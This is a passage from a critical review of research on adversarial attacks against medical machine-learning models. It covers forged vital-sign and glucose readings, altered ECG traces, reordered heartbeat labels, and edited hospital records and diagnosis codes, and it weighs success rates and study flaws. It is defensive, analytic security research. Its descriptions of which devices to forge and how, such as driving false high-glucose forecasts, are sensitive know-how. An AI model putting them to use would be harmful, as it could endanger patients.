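The readings came from separate public databases. Glucose came from a collection of diabetes records, haemoglobin from household health surveys, and heart rate partly from a database of synthetic fetal ECGs. Sleep and motion both came from a database of sleep recordings, even though two of the states are walking and exercise. *HealthGuard* (Newaz, Sikder and colleagues, 2019) had built the data for an attack detector in the same way, merging signals from different sources into one array per minute. A single "patient" may therefore have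 one person's pulse and another person's glucose.

In a real patient, one device's readings can be checked against another's. Someone who is short of oxygen tends to breathe faster and have a faster pulse, and a worse shortage usually increases both further. In merged records, the readings go together only because the researchers gave them the same label, so a very low saturation isn't linked to a very fast pulse among the records labelled "abnormal oxygen level". A classifier trained on such records can't learn to use this finer agreement between devices, so an attacker might have to compromise more devices in a real hospital than in the simulation. But real conditions probably overlap more than the simulated states do, which would leave more patients near a border where a small change is enough to alter the classification. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

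Another difficulty is how the researchers defined the states. They treated readings within the usual human ranges as normal, for example an oxygen saturation of at least 94% or a glucose level of 70 to 130 mg/dl. If a record is labelled "abnormal oxygen level" whenever saturation is below 94%, an attacker who raises the reading from 91% to 97% changes the output of even a perfect classifier, because the altered record no longer meets the definition. The patient is in just as much danger, but the attack exploits trust in the sensor rather than a flaw in the model. Newaz and colleagues don't separate such attacks from those that exploit the model, and a better classifier would prevent only the second kind.

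### Evasion results

Each of the four main evasion attacks ran against a different type of model.

| Attack | What the algorithm needs | Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy drop (points) | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Output labels | Decision tree | 90.16% | 32.27 | 15.68% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Parameters | Neural network | 85.14% | 24.14 | 20.43% |
| Fast gradient | Parameters | Logistic regression | 88.11% | 3.02 | 0.26% |
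| ZOO | Scores for every label | Random forest | 90.21% | 12.29 | 8.22% |

The two headline figures come from different attacks on different models. HopSkipJump did the most untargeted damage and left the decision tree 57.89% accurate. The Carlini-Wagner attack had the highest targeted success rate. (The paper's own discussion gives that distinction to HopSkipJump, at 15.68%, but its introduction and its table of results both contain the higher figure.)

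An accuracy drop can be converted into a success rate if the attack is counted only on inputs that the classifier originally got right. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright use the formula

accuracy under attack = accuracy before × (1 − success rate).

By this formula, HopSkipJump changed 35.8% of the decision tree's correct outputs, and the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 28.4% of the neural network's. The figures for ZOO and the fast gradient method are 13.6% and 3.4%. All four are higher than the corresponding targeted rates, as expected. The size of the difference is less informative, because Newaz and colleagues ran the targeted attacks on an unspecified portion of the data and don't explain how they chose the target conditions. With ten wrong labels available, always aiming for the easiest one could give a much higher targeted rate than picking one at random.

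The fast gradient method shows no sign of having steered the classifier toward its target labels. Its reported targeted success rate was 0.26%, below the rate of about 0.34% expected by chance if its few untargeted errors were spread evenly over the ten wrong labels.

Newaz and colleagues give no perturbation budget for these results, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright count an attack as successful only if the change stays below a stated distance. Without such a limit, HopSkipJump should succeed on nearly every record, because it starts from readings that already have a wrong label and then only makes the change smaller. Yet it failed on most records here, perhaps because of a cap on the change, a small number of queries or a failure to find starting points. The Carlini-Wagner result is also puzzling, because the attack fooled image networks every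 time in 2016 but left more than 70% of the correct outputs intact here.

The 3.02-point drop for logistic regression is probably the least reliable guide to a model's robustness. The fast gradient method is exact for logistic regression with two labels and should still be a reasonable attack with eleven, so a small step size would explain the result better than a robust model would. The tiny input changes that ZOO usually tests seldom alter a random forest's output, so larger ones might have made the attack more effective.

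The paper groups HopSkipJump with the white-box attacks and has ZOO as its only black-box attack. But HopSkipJump needs only the model's output labels, and *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, classes it as black-box. The paper's grouping could suggest that hiding the model from the attacker reduces the damage from 32 points to 12. If the attacks are sorted by the information they need, the one that needs the least causes the largest drop. Neither ordering isolates the effect of the attacker's knowledge, because the model changed every time the attack did.

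Four attacks and four models make 16 possible pairings. The fast gradient and Carlini-Wagner attacks need gradients, so they can't be run on the decision tree or the random forest, which leaves 12 pairings. The researchers reported four of these. If they had run HopSkipJump on all four models, they could have compared the models under one attack. Running the Carlini-Wagner attack on logistic regression would also have let them compare it fairly with the fast gradient method.

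Two of the models had different accuracies before the two sets of attacks. The neural network had an accuracy of 91.42% before the poisoning tests and 85.14% before the evasion tests, and the random forest had 95.37% and 90.21%. The decision tree and logistic regression each had the same accuracy before both. With 5,100 test records, random variation in which records are chosen for testing typically shifts accuracy by about half a point, so it can't account for differences of 6.28 and 5.16 points. The researchers may have retrained the two models with other settings or on other data. The evasion results for the neural network and random forest apply to the less accurate versions.

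### Limits on how far the readings may move

In a separate test, Newaz and colleagues set three caps on how much the attacker could change the readings, including 10% and 20%. Among untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump reduced accuracy the most under every cap, and the fast gradient method reduced it the least. ZOO reduced accuracy by 8.28 points at both 10% and 20%. This can happen with a random forest because a higher cap makes no difference unless it lets a reading reach the next threshold.

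The order was different for targeted attacks, which aim for a particular diagnosis. ZOO, the only attack that the paper calls black-box, had the highest success rate under all three caps, although it was again tested on a different model from the other attacks. With a cap of 10%, HopSkipJump and the fast gradient method never succeeded.

The paper doesn't make clear what the percentage is relative to. If it is relative to the current reading, a cap of 10% lets the attacker raise an oxygen saturation of 90% to 99%, which looks healthy. The same cap would only lower a heart rate of 120 to 108 and a glucose level of 200 to 180, both still above the normal range. If it is relative to the range of values in the data, and saturation runs from 70% to 100%, the attacker can add only 3 points, which raises the saturation to a still abnormal 93%. The definition could therefore determine which device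 appears most vulnerable, regardless of what the classifier has learned. A cap in clinical units, set separately for each device, would avoid this problem.

Staying within a cap doesn't make readings plausible either. Newaz and colleagues don't report having a clinician review the altered readings or using a rule to keep vital signs consistent with one another. In *ROAST* (2026), a later study of how to train anomaly detectors against evasion, the attacker can alter one or more vital signs on their way from the sensor to the app but must keep them within feasible ranges. The attacker has also compromised the phone and can read the other features, including any the patient typed in, which makes it possible to forge a heart rate that still fits the patient's blood pressure.

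Reading a device's data and forging it are therefore separate abilities, and the 2020 paper counts only the devices an attacker must forge. An attack that changes only the heart rate may depend on first seeing the blood pressure, glucose and breathing rate. An outsider who can intercept only one device's signal could not carry out such an attack, even though the paper counts it as a one-device attack.

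### Which devices the attacks needed

Newaz and colleagues counted devices using the leaf search on the decision tree and published six examples. Their paper also lists the vital signs they associate with each state, and the last column below compares the examples with that list.

| True state | Reported state | Readings forged | Association with the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | Stroke | Glucose | High cholesterol only |
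| High blood pressure | Stroke | Glucose | High blood pressure only |
| Abnormal oxygen level | Stroke | Glucose, heart rate | Glucose: abnormal oxygen only; heart rate: both |
| Stroke | Abnormal oxygen level | Glucose, haemoglobin | Glucose: abnormal oxygen only; haemoglobin: stroke only |
| Sleeping | Drunk | Alcohol | Not sleeping; "drunk" isn't on the list |
| Stress | Heart attack | Oxygen | Neither |

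One device was enough in four of the six cases, and two devices were enough in the other two. Newaz and colleagues conclude that the glucose, heart-rate and oxygen devices are the most affected. The six cases support this only for glucose, which appears four times. Heart rate and oxygen appear once each, as do haemoglobin and alcohol.

The case for glucose is also weaker than it looks, because all four of its appearances involve stroke, one of only three states that the researchers do not associate with glucose. A glucose reading is a natural way to tell stroke from the diseases in these examples, so a different selection might have put another device first. The 11 states allow 110 combinations of a true state and a wrong one, and the six examples cover only five. The sixth example ends in "drunk", which isn't one of the 11 states. *HealthGuard* included that state, so it may be left over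 from the earlier work.

In some of the examples, the system's label would contradict the reading at the bedside. When the system mislabels a patient with an abnormal oxygen level as a stroke patient, the attacker has left the oximeter reading unchanged, so the monitor would still show low oxygen. In the reverse case, the system reports an abnormal oxygen level although the attacker never touched the oximeter. A nurse who checked both the reading and the label might notice. The stress example is odd because forging the oxygen reading produces a heart attack label although the researchers associate oxygen with neither state, so an attacker choosing devices from their list would have tried a different one.

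The examples also don't show how often each attack works. A path through the tree that changes the classification from stress to heart attack may exist for every stressed patient or for just a few. The device counts may be too high, since the search covers only neighbouring leaves.

Newaz and colleagues then removed devices and repeated the attacks:

| Devices removed | Highest targeted success rate | Attack |
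|---|---|---|
| None | 20.43% | Carlini-Wagner |
| Glucose | 14.59% | Carlini-Wagner |
| Glucose, oxygen | 12.24% | Carlini-Wagner |
| Glucose, oxygen, heart rate | 8.23% | HopSkipJump |

In the untargeted version, HopSkipJump caused the largest accuracy drop at every stage and the fast gradient method caused the smallest. The researchers take the decline as evidence that attacks weaken as the number of devices falls.

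The paper describes this as removing devices from the healthcare system, which is different from taking them out of the attacker's control. Without a glucose sensor, the classifier has fewer features and needs retraining, and its accuracy before the attack may change. In a device-level attack, a glucose sensor outside the attacker's control still sends true readings, which can keep the classifier's output correct. A hospital deciding which device to secure first needs to know about this second situation.

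The study also didn't compare this result with removing three other devices, such as the smartwatch, the alcohol monitor and the haemoglobin meter. Having fewer readings to alter would weaken most attacks, so the fall from 20.43% to 8.23% doesn't establish that glucose, oxygen and heart rate matter more than the rest. They don't seem to be the only weak points, because the attacker still reached the chosen condition about one time in twelve without them.

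### Poisoning and the random forest

For the poisoning tests, Newaz and colleagues altered 10%, 20% or 30% of the 11,900 training records, up to 3,570 records. They assumed an attacker with access to the processing unit during training.

| Model | Accuracy before | Drop at 10% | Drop at 20% | Drop at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.37% | 1.65 | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| Decision tree | 90.16% | 4.31 | 15.88 | 27.31 |
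| Neural network | 91.42% | 10.28 | 13.14 | 27.32 |
| Logistic regression | 88.11% | 9.28 | 18.93 | 28.21 |

The random forest lost little accuracy, while the other three models lost 27 to 28 percentage points. The random forest averages many trees, which may explain much of the difference. A single decision tree that fits its training data closely also reproduces the false labels, so a patient whose readings resemble a poisoned record gets that record's wrong label. If 30% of the labels are false, such a tree should lose roughly 30% of its accuracy. The observed loss of 27.31 points is 30.3% of the original 90.16%.

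In a random forest, a false record affects only the trees trained on it. If each tree independently had a 30% chance of being wrong about a patient, a majority of 11 trees would be wrong 7.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 trees less than once in 10,000.

Real trees share many of their training records, so their errors are not independent and voting helps less than this. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, flipped 30% of the labels at random in three data sets with two labels each. A single forest lost 16.1 points of accuracy on both the molecule and phone malware data, and 10.8 on spam. They then divided the training data into 21 separate parts, trained a forest on each and took a majority vote. The losses fell to 3.7, 0.6 and less than 0.1 points. These forests shared no records, so their errors were closer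 to independent. Before any attack, however, they were between 1.7 and 4.8 points less accurate than the single forest.

The forest in the 2020 simulation did far better than these single forests, possibly because it had 11 possible labels. Random false labels are then spread over ten wrong answers, so the true label keeps a comfortable lead in the vote, whereas with two labels every false label supports the same wrong answer.

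It is also possible that the attack changed readings rather than labels. Newaz and colleagues write in one place that they altered the "vital status" of the training data, which could mean the readings, and in another that the attacker manipulates the patient's "output status", which sounds like the labels. Anisetti and colleagues found that altering features had almost no effect on random forests, even when the new values were zeros or outside the valid range. If Newaz and colleagues altered readings, the forest's small loss would be expected.

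Logistic regression's loss of 28.21 points is harder to explain under either interpretation. The model has only one weight per feature for each label, far too few to memorise thousands of random false labels, and random errors should largely cancel out. The loss therefore suggests that the poisoning was systematic, for instance by always relabelling one condition as the same other condition. Such an attack would also be more dangerous than random damage, since it could make the model consistently miss one disease.

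The increase in the forest's loss from 1.65 to 2.15 points is too small to count as a trend. The unattacked forests in the two parts of the paper differ by more than 4.3 points, and Newaz and colleagues report no repeated runs, whereas Anisetti and colleagues averaged five. The difference between the forest and the other three models is much too large to be explained by such variation. But this result comes from one way of poisoning one data set, and the paper doesn't show that a forest would resist an attacker who chose the false records to target it.

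### A design that isolates knowledge

A study measuring how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker would need records in which all the signals come from the same patients at the same time. The researchers would train the models once and run every attack on the same test patients, with the same caps in clinical units and the same rules for plausible combinations of readings. The first attacker would know everything, the second would lack only the parameters, and each of the others would lack the parameters and one other item.

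| Also unknown to the attacker | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | Trains a surrogate of the correct type on the original training data |
| Model type | Trains surrogates of other types on the same data |
| Data distribution | Trains a surrogate of the correct type on another hospital's records |
| System architecture | Guesses which features each device supplies and over what period the system averages them |
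| Output labels | Trains a surrogate that separates only "alarm" from "no alarm" |

The parameters have to go first because anyone who holds them also knows the model type and most of the architecture. The difference in success between the first two rows is then the effect of not knowing the model type, and the same comparison works for the remaining rows. The four items in the lower rows may also matter more in combination. An attacker might cope with unfamiliar data if they know the model type, or with an unknown model type if they have the original data, but lacking both could defeat the attack. Testing every combination of the four would take 16 versions of the attacker for each type of model.

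None of these attackers submits queries. Access to the system's answers is a separate advantage, so the researchers would repeat the whole series with a fixed number of queries, first with the system returning only labels and then with it returning scores.

Each attacker should also use the best algorithm their knowledge permits. Otherwise, an attack that fails because its algorithm is weak could appear to fail because the attacker lacks information, as may have happened with the fast gradient method in 2020. One solution is to run several algorithms and count a patient as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. For every patient, the researchers would record the untargeted result, the result for each of the ten wrong conditions, and the smallest number of devices the attacker had to read and to forge.

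Random changes of the same size would serve as a control. If they fooled the classifier almost as often as the computed changes, the model would have a problem with noisy sensors even without an attacker.

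## Experiments that alter one signal or one patient record

The eight-device simulation merged readings from different people, so it shows little about how well its attacks would work on a real patient's data. Other researchers have attacked models trained on real glucose readings, heart traces, hospital records and health surveys. Most of them state clearly which inputs the attacker may alter, but they disagree widely about what makes an altered input believable.

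### Forging only the glucose readings

The closest test of a device-level attack on patient data comes from *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024). The target is an insulin management system for people with diabetes. A continuous glucose monitor, a body-worn sensor, sends a reading to a phone app about every five minutes. The app passes the readings to a server, where a model predicts the patient's glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app then uses the forecast to suggest an insulin dose or send one to a pump. The attacker wants the model to forecast high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low, which could lead to an insulin overdose.

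The attacker can alter only the monitor's readings, by exploiting a weakness in the Bluetooth link. They can see the finger-prick readings, meals and insulin doses stored on the phone, but can't change them. They don't know the model's structure or parameters and don't have its training data. This is a one-device attack if we count only devices whose readings are altered, but the attacker has to break into both the Bluetooth link and the phone.

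The patient data came from OhioT1DM, a public set of recordings from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The model in the commercial app that the researchers had in mind is secret, so they attacked a published long short-term memory network (LSTM) instead. An LSTM is a neural network that processes readings in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. There was one model for each patient and a seventh trained on data from all six patients. Before the attack, the models' forecasts had a typical error of about 18 mg/dl.

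Elnawawy and colleagues found the forged readings with a search tool called URET. It starts from the true input and looks for a sequence of permitted operations, such as raising or replacing a glucose value, that produces the wrong output. The user decides which features may change, sets bounds on them and specifies any links between them. In this attack, the glucose value had to agree with a separate feature marking missing readings, so that the model wouldn't treat a gap as a glucose level of zero. URET doesn't need gradients, but it ranks candidates by their effect on the model's predictions, so the attacker must be able to query the model or a similar one.

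Forged glucose readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dl for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dl for one who had recently eaten. The researchers count glucose above the lower limits as high, and 499 is the highest reading in the data. The attack succeeded if the model forecast high glucose.

| True glucose level | Situation | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
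| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% (patient 2) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% (patient 2) | 97.9% (patient 5) |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% (patient 3) | 100% (patient 5) |

These rates are weaker evidence about the model than they seem, because every forged reading is already at or above the level that counts as high. An attacker who could replace the latest reading with 200 would always fool even the simplest forecast, which predicts that glucose in half an hour will be the same as now. As with the oxygen example in the 2020 simulation, much of this attack may exploit trust in the sensor. Feeding the models a constant 200, without any search, would show how much URET adds.

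The changes are also large. Raising a reading from 70 to 180 mg/dl adds 110 mg/dl, about six times the model's usual error. A patient could have any of the forged values, but couldn't necessarily get from one to the next in five minutes. The bounds apply to each reading separately and don't limit how fast glucose may rise. A check on the rate of change might therefore catch an attack that passes a check on the values themselves.

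Success rates are higher for fasting patients because of the experiment's set-up. The fasting attacker can use every value available to the after-meal attacker, plus those from 125 to 180, and has to push the forecast past a lower threshold. On the same record, a perfect search would therefore do at least as well under the fasting rules.

The differences between patients are harder to explain. Elnawawy and colleagues hypothesize that some patients' richer histories produced more robust models. If that were the whole explanation, we would expect the same patient to have the lowest rates in every row of the table, but patient 2 has the lowest rates when glucose is normal and patient 3 when it is low. Another possible explanation is that some models rely more on meals and insulin doses, which the attacker can't change. Chance may also play a part, since there are only six patients and low readings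 are usually much rarer than normal ones. Training all six models on equally long histories would test the hypothesis directly.

The experiment stops at the forecast and doesn't calculate a dose. In the table, a forecast that barely crosses the threshold counts as a success just as much as one that goes far beyond it, although the two could lead to very different doses. Suppose a dosing rule aims for 110 mg/dl and assumes that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dl. For a patient whose level is really 80, a false forecast of 126 would lead to a dose of about 0.3 units, which would bring the patient down to 64, somewhat too low but probably not an emergency. A false forecast of 260 would lead to a dose of 3 units, which would likely cause an emergency because it is enough to lower glucose by 150, nearly twice the patient's actual level.

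### Heart traces that look unchanged

An ECG gives an attacker many more values to change. A 30-second trace sampled 300 times a second contains 9,000 values, so each change can be very small, much as in an image. But a change that nobody would see in an image can be obvious in a trace, because people judge a line by its shape. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that a Carlini-Wagner-type attack, which kept the Euclidean size of the change small, added runs of little peaks that hearts almost never produce.

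They therefore measured the change δ by its roughness instead:

roughness = variance of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁) over all neighbouring points *i* − 1 and *i*.

Adding 0.1 to every point gives a roughness of 0, because neighbouring points change by the same amount. Alternately adding and subtracting 0.1 from point to point gives differences of 0.2 and −0.2 and a roughness of 0.04. The two changes have the same Euclidean size, but only the second makes the line jagged. To reduce this jaggedness, Han and colleagues had smoothed their alterations with a bell-shaped filter.

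Chen, Huang and colleagues made white-box attacks on a neural network that sorted short traces from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other abnormal rhythm and noise. They took 1,300 traces that the network had classified correctly and tried to make it assign each one to each of the three other classes, for a total of 3,900 targeted attacks. With the Euclidean measure, the success rate ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on the true and target classes. It was at least 99.7% with the roughness measure and 100% with a combination of the two.

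Rates this high are unsurprising for a white-box attack that may change the trace as much as it needs to. The researchers' test of how people perceived the altered traces is more informative. They showed 57 online workers an original trace and two altered versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. The workers judged the smoother version closer than the Euclidean one in 81% of comparisons.

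Three cardiologists then classified 12 original traces and 36 altered ones in random order. They gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, although the network had misclassified the altered versions. They based their diagnoses on the intervals between the peaks, whereas most of the alterations were in the troughs, and they attributed the small irregularities to instrument noise.

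The cardiologists did just as well on the jagged Euclidean traces as on the smooth ones. Their verdicts therefore show that the alterations didn't change the correct diagnosis, but they don't show that smoothing made tampering harder to spot. To test that, researchers would have to ask cardiologists which traces had been altered.

An attacker could avoid all this computation by submitting the ECG of someone who has the desired diagnosis. But ECGs are distinctive enough to identify people, so a system that compares each trace with the patient's earlier ones could detect the swap, whereas a small alteration keeps the patient's own pattern.

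### Changing the signal before the device records it

An attacker who can't reach the digital trace might disturb the electrical signal itself with electromagnetic interference. Chen, Huang and colleagues didn't have the equipment to try this, so they simulated four difficulties that such an attacker would face:

- The attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, so the interference may be out of step with the heartbeat.
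- ECG machines filter out very slow drifts and the hum of the mains supply, along with any part of the interference at those frequencies.
- The attacker has to be near the patient and will want to finish quickly.
- The attacker has to prepare the interference from an earlier recording, and the heartbeats it meets will be different.

To make the interference withstand filtering and shifts in timing, the researchers removed the frequencies that would be filtered out and optimised it for the average result over many random time shifts. They then added each interference signal to 100 other traces of the same class, with 200 random shifts, and passed it through one of two filters. The targeted success rate was at least 97.4% for every combination of true and target class.

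The method sets a minimum size for the disturbance so that it keeps working when the timing or the patient changes. The cardiologists saw only alterations tailored to individual digital traces, so their verdicts don't apply to this stronger interference. When the researchers shortened the disturbance from 30 seconds to as little as 5, the success rate usually fell sharply. The main exception was the target "other abnormal rhythm", probably because that class covers so many different patterns. An attacker who only wants to raise a false alarm could therefore succeed with a shorter disturbance than one who wants to make a dangerous rhythm look normal.

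This kind of simulation leaves out much of what could go wrong in a room, such as patient movement, electrode position or interference picked up by the electrode wires. The result is best read as evidence that timing and filtering alone wouldn't stop the attack.

### Changing only the order of events

An attacker may not need to alter any values. *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) changed only the order in which a heart monitor processed genuine heartbeats. The monitor uses conformal prediction, a method that can report several plausible labels for an uncertain case instead of only the most likely one. If the classifier rates a beat as probably normal but possibly ventricular (an abnormal beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers), the monitor can report both labels.

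The monitor keeps a threshold *q* for each type of beat and reports a type if 1 − *p* ≤ *q*, where *p* is the probability the classifier assigns to that type. It adjusts the thresholds when it receives a doctor's labels for earlier beats. If a beat was ventricular and the monitor left that label out, the ventricular threshold rises by 0.072, which makes the monitor more likely to report the label. If the monitor included it, the threshold falls by 0.008. These changes cancel out when the monitor misses one ventricular beat in ten, the intended rate. In tests on a standard set of heart recordings, this procedure recovered 70% of the ventricular beats that one classifier had missed and 73% of those that another had missed.

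The attacker picks one of these recovered beats and rearranges the 24 or 16 events before it, moving each by at most eight or four places. The attacker tries to make verdicts on beats that the monitor caught arrive before the target, and verdicts on beats that it missed arrive afterwards. In one recording, 1 − *p* was 0.906 for the target beat. Reordering lowered the threshold from 0.959 to 0.880, so the beat lost its "ventricular" label. The drop of 0.079 is close to the combined effect of delaying the verdict on one missed beat (0.072) and bringing forward the verdict on one caught beat (0.008).

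| Recordings | Classifier | Ventricular labels suppressed | Rate with random reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data set | Extra Trees | 4 of 6 | 4.4% |
| First data set | Gradient boosting | 6 of 10 | 12.0% |
| Second data set | Extra Trees | 5 of 15 | 5.0% |
| Second data set | Gradient boosting | 5 of 15 | 4.5% |

Both classifiers combine many decision trees. The random reorderings obeyed the same limits as the attack, so they provide a control that the 2020 simulation lacked. They show that a carefully chosen order does far more damage than ordinary network delays of the same size would. However, there were only six targets, and Vashagh and Vashagh give a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 90% for the success rate of 4 out of 6. The attack also depends on how far events may move. When the limit was four places instead of eight, it succeeded on only one of the same six targets.

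The attacker needs to know the classifier's scores, thresholds and update rule. The set-up is also unusually convenient, because the monitor receives a verified label for every beat only two or four beats later, faster than any doctor could provide one. If labels arrived more slowly and for only some beats, an attacker might have fewer useful ones to rearrange, or might be able to delay the crucial ones without anyone noticing. The experiment doesn't show which would happen. It does show that checking whether readings are plausible isn't enough to protect a model that keeps adjusting itself, since every reading in this attack is real.

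### Which laboratory values change a prediction

Hospital records combine many measurements taken at different times, so an attacker has to choose which measurements to alter and from which times. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Sun, Tang and colleagues studied an LSTM that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. They used a white-box attack to find where an accidental error in a record would matter most.

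Each patient's record was a grid of 19 measurements (6 vital signs and 13 laboratory tests) over 48 hours, or 912 entries. The researchers looked for the smallest total absolute change that flipped the prediction. At each step, the algorithm cancelled any change below a certain size, which left most entries unchanged. For more than half of the patients who the model correctly predicted would survive, altering 3% of the entries, about 27, was enough to change the prediction to death. No entry changed by more than 15% of that measurement's range. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder.

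The attack mostly altered recent entries, as one might expect with a model that gradually loses information about older ones. To rank the measurements, Sun and colleagues took the largest change the attack made to each entry in any patient, multiplied it by the share of patients in whom that entry changed, and added up each measurement's results over the 48 hours.

| Rank | Survival changed to death | Death changed to survival |
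|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | Creatinine |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide | Sodium |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | Lactate |
| 4 | Glucose | Bicarbonate |
| 5 | Creatinine | Acidity (pH) |

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, so it makes sense that a mortality model uses both. In two example patients, however, the attack lowered creatinine to turn a prediction of survival into one of death, and raised it to do the reverse. Overstating sodium around eight hours before the prediction pushed the model toward predicting survival, but overstating it at the time of the prediction pushed the model toward predicting death. An attacker relying on medical common sense would probably not have guessed the effects of changing creatinine or sodium.

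The five highest-ranked measurements in each direction are all laboratory tests. Heart rate comes seventh in one direction and fifteenth in the other, and temperature is near the bottom in both. An attacker who controlled only the bedside monitor therefore couldn't alter the inputs that this attack used most. But the attack could alter any of the 19 measurements, so the ranking doesn't show whether the six vital signs alone would have been enough. A high score is also meant to indicate a weakness, but part of the score is the size of the largest change, which could come from a single patient who was hard to attack.

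The grid also differs considerably from what a laboratory machine produces. Laboratories don't run all 13 tests every hour, so the researchers filled gaps with the patient's average. Altering one real result would shift that average and change many other entries, but the attack can change one filled-in entry without affecting the others. To do that in practice, an attacker would need access to the data after the hospital had processed it.

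Sun and colleagues set no strict limits on plausibility. They chose sparse changes partly because altering many entries could suggest diseases that the patient doesn't have, but a sparse change can also produce an impossible record. For example, the table above includes blood acidity, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide. Acidity depends on the ratio of the other two, so a record in which only one of the three has changed may contradict basic chemistry.

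### Adding and removing diagnoses

Many records consist of codes for diagnoses and drugs instead of measurements, so an attacker can't change them by small amounts. In *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can add, remove or replace whole codes. The attack targets survival models, which predict the time until an event, in this case acute kidney injury. A hospital could use such predictions to decide whom to treat first.

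The black-box attack tries removing each code and adding related ones, and records how far each change moves the predicted time. It then prioritizes changes that have a large effect but keep the record similar to the original. A new code must belong to the same branch of a medical classification as an existing code, and the two must usually occur together in real records. The second condition rules out contradictions such as giving a patient both type 1 and type 2 diabetes. A neural network also compares the whole altered record with the original, and the attack stops if the similarity falls below 0.90.

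Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues measured the damage with the concordance index, the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfectly reversed order 0.

| Model | Before attack | After random changes | After SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
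| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Values close to 0 mean that the attack almost completely reversed the order. The attack altered the records of all 3,549 test patients and used their true outcomes to plan the new order. A real attacker couldn't know when each patient's kidneys would fail. The researchers suggest that an early medical assessment or a previous prediction might replace this knowledge, but they didn't measure how well the attack works with either.

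Most of the test patients (84%) had no kidney injury during observation. Much of the damage to CoxCC and DeepSurv came from ranking these patients ahead of those who did. When the researchers tested only patients with a known date of injury, the index fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for CoxCC and from 0.55 to 0.41 for DeepSurv. It still fell to about 0.06 for the other two models. Which model looks most vulnerable therefore depends on which patients are tested.

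The similarity score may not match a doctor's idea of similarity. In one example, the attack changed 11 of a patient's 44 codes by removing two, replacing four and adding five. This cut the predicted time to kidney injury by 28%, yet the score was still 0.96. Heart attack was the diagnosis that the attack added most often, in about 12% of cases. That diagnosis may well be statistically compatible with a record full of heart disease, but the patient's doctor would know that the heart attack had never happened.

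### Medical rules for questionnaire answers

Another way to keep altered data believable is to write rules in advance. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) uses 247 such rules. The attacks target a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers, then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The data came from a US health survey, and the attacker had white-box access to the 50 features.

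Some of the rules describe typical patients instead of possible ones. One limits systolic blood pressure to 140 for anyone under 60, which would exclude many people with high blood pressure. Another requires anyone with chronic obstructive lung disease to have smoked or had harmful exposure at work, although some patients have no such history. The rules can also allow strange changes. Liu acknowledges that under the largest budgets the attack might change a 20-year-old's age to 60, which a clinician would notice immediately but an online service might not.

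The abstract gives a 97.6% success rate in producing clinically plausible samples. This appears to be the share of experimental configurations (41 of 42) that passed a first check on the bounds, not the share of altered questionnaires that a doctor would find believable.

Averaged over seven perturbation budgets, the success rate ranged from 33% for the fast gradient method to 65% for AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. These averages are hard to interpret because the budgets ran from 5% of a feature's range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1) to the entire range. At the smallest budget, the fast gradient method succeeded 18% of the time and AutoAttack 37%. At the largest, the rates were 57% and 91%. The rates at the smallest budget are more relevant to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

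The success rates are also a poor measure of the more dangerous error, classifying a high-risk person as low-risk. Only 4.5% of the people in the data died within four years. The model was 89% accurate, and Liu attacked the records of 1,000 people chosen at random from those it had classified correctly. If the test data had the same death rate, no more than about 50 of them could have been in the high-risk group. Nearly all the successes would then be false alarms, and an attack could have failed on every high-risk person without changing the success rate much.

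### Knowledge, access and consequences

The success rates in these experiments can't be ranked because they come from experiments that differ in what the attacker knows, what the attacker may alter and what counts as success.

| Experiment | What the attacker knows | What the attacker alters | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elnawawy and colleagues | The patient's other inputs and the model's predictions, but not its parameters | Readings from one glucose sensor | Forecast of glucose |
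| Chen, Huang and colleagues | The model's parameters | One ECG trace of about 9,000 values | Diagnosis of heart rhythm |
| Vashagh and Vashagh | The classifier's scores and the monitor's rules | The order of 16 or 24 events | Possible labels for one heartbeat |
| Sun and colleagues | The model's parameters | About 27 of 912 entries | Prediction of death in hospital |
| Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues | Predicted times and true outcomes | Diagnosis and drug codes, 11 of 44 in one example | Order of patients by urgency |
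| Liu | The model's parameters | Up to 50 survey features | Prediction of death within four years |

Only the glucose experiment restricts the attacker to one device while the model still receives true data from other sources. The ECG models take a single input signal, so attacks on them do not show whether a system that also had a pulse oximeter would make the same mistake. The attacks on patient records can alter entries from any department or device. Sun and colleagues' method could test device-level attacks if it penalised the number of devices involved instead of treating every entry separately.

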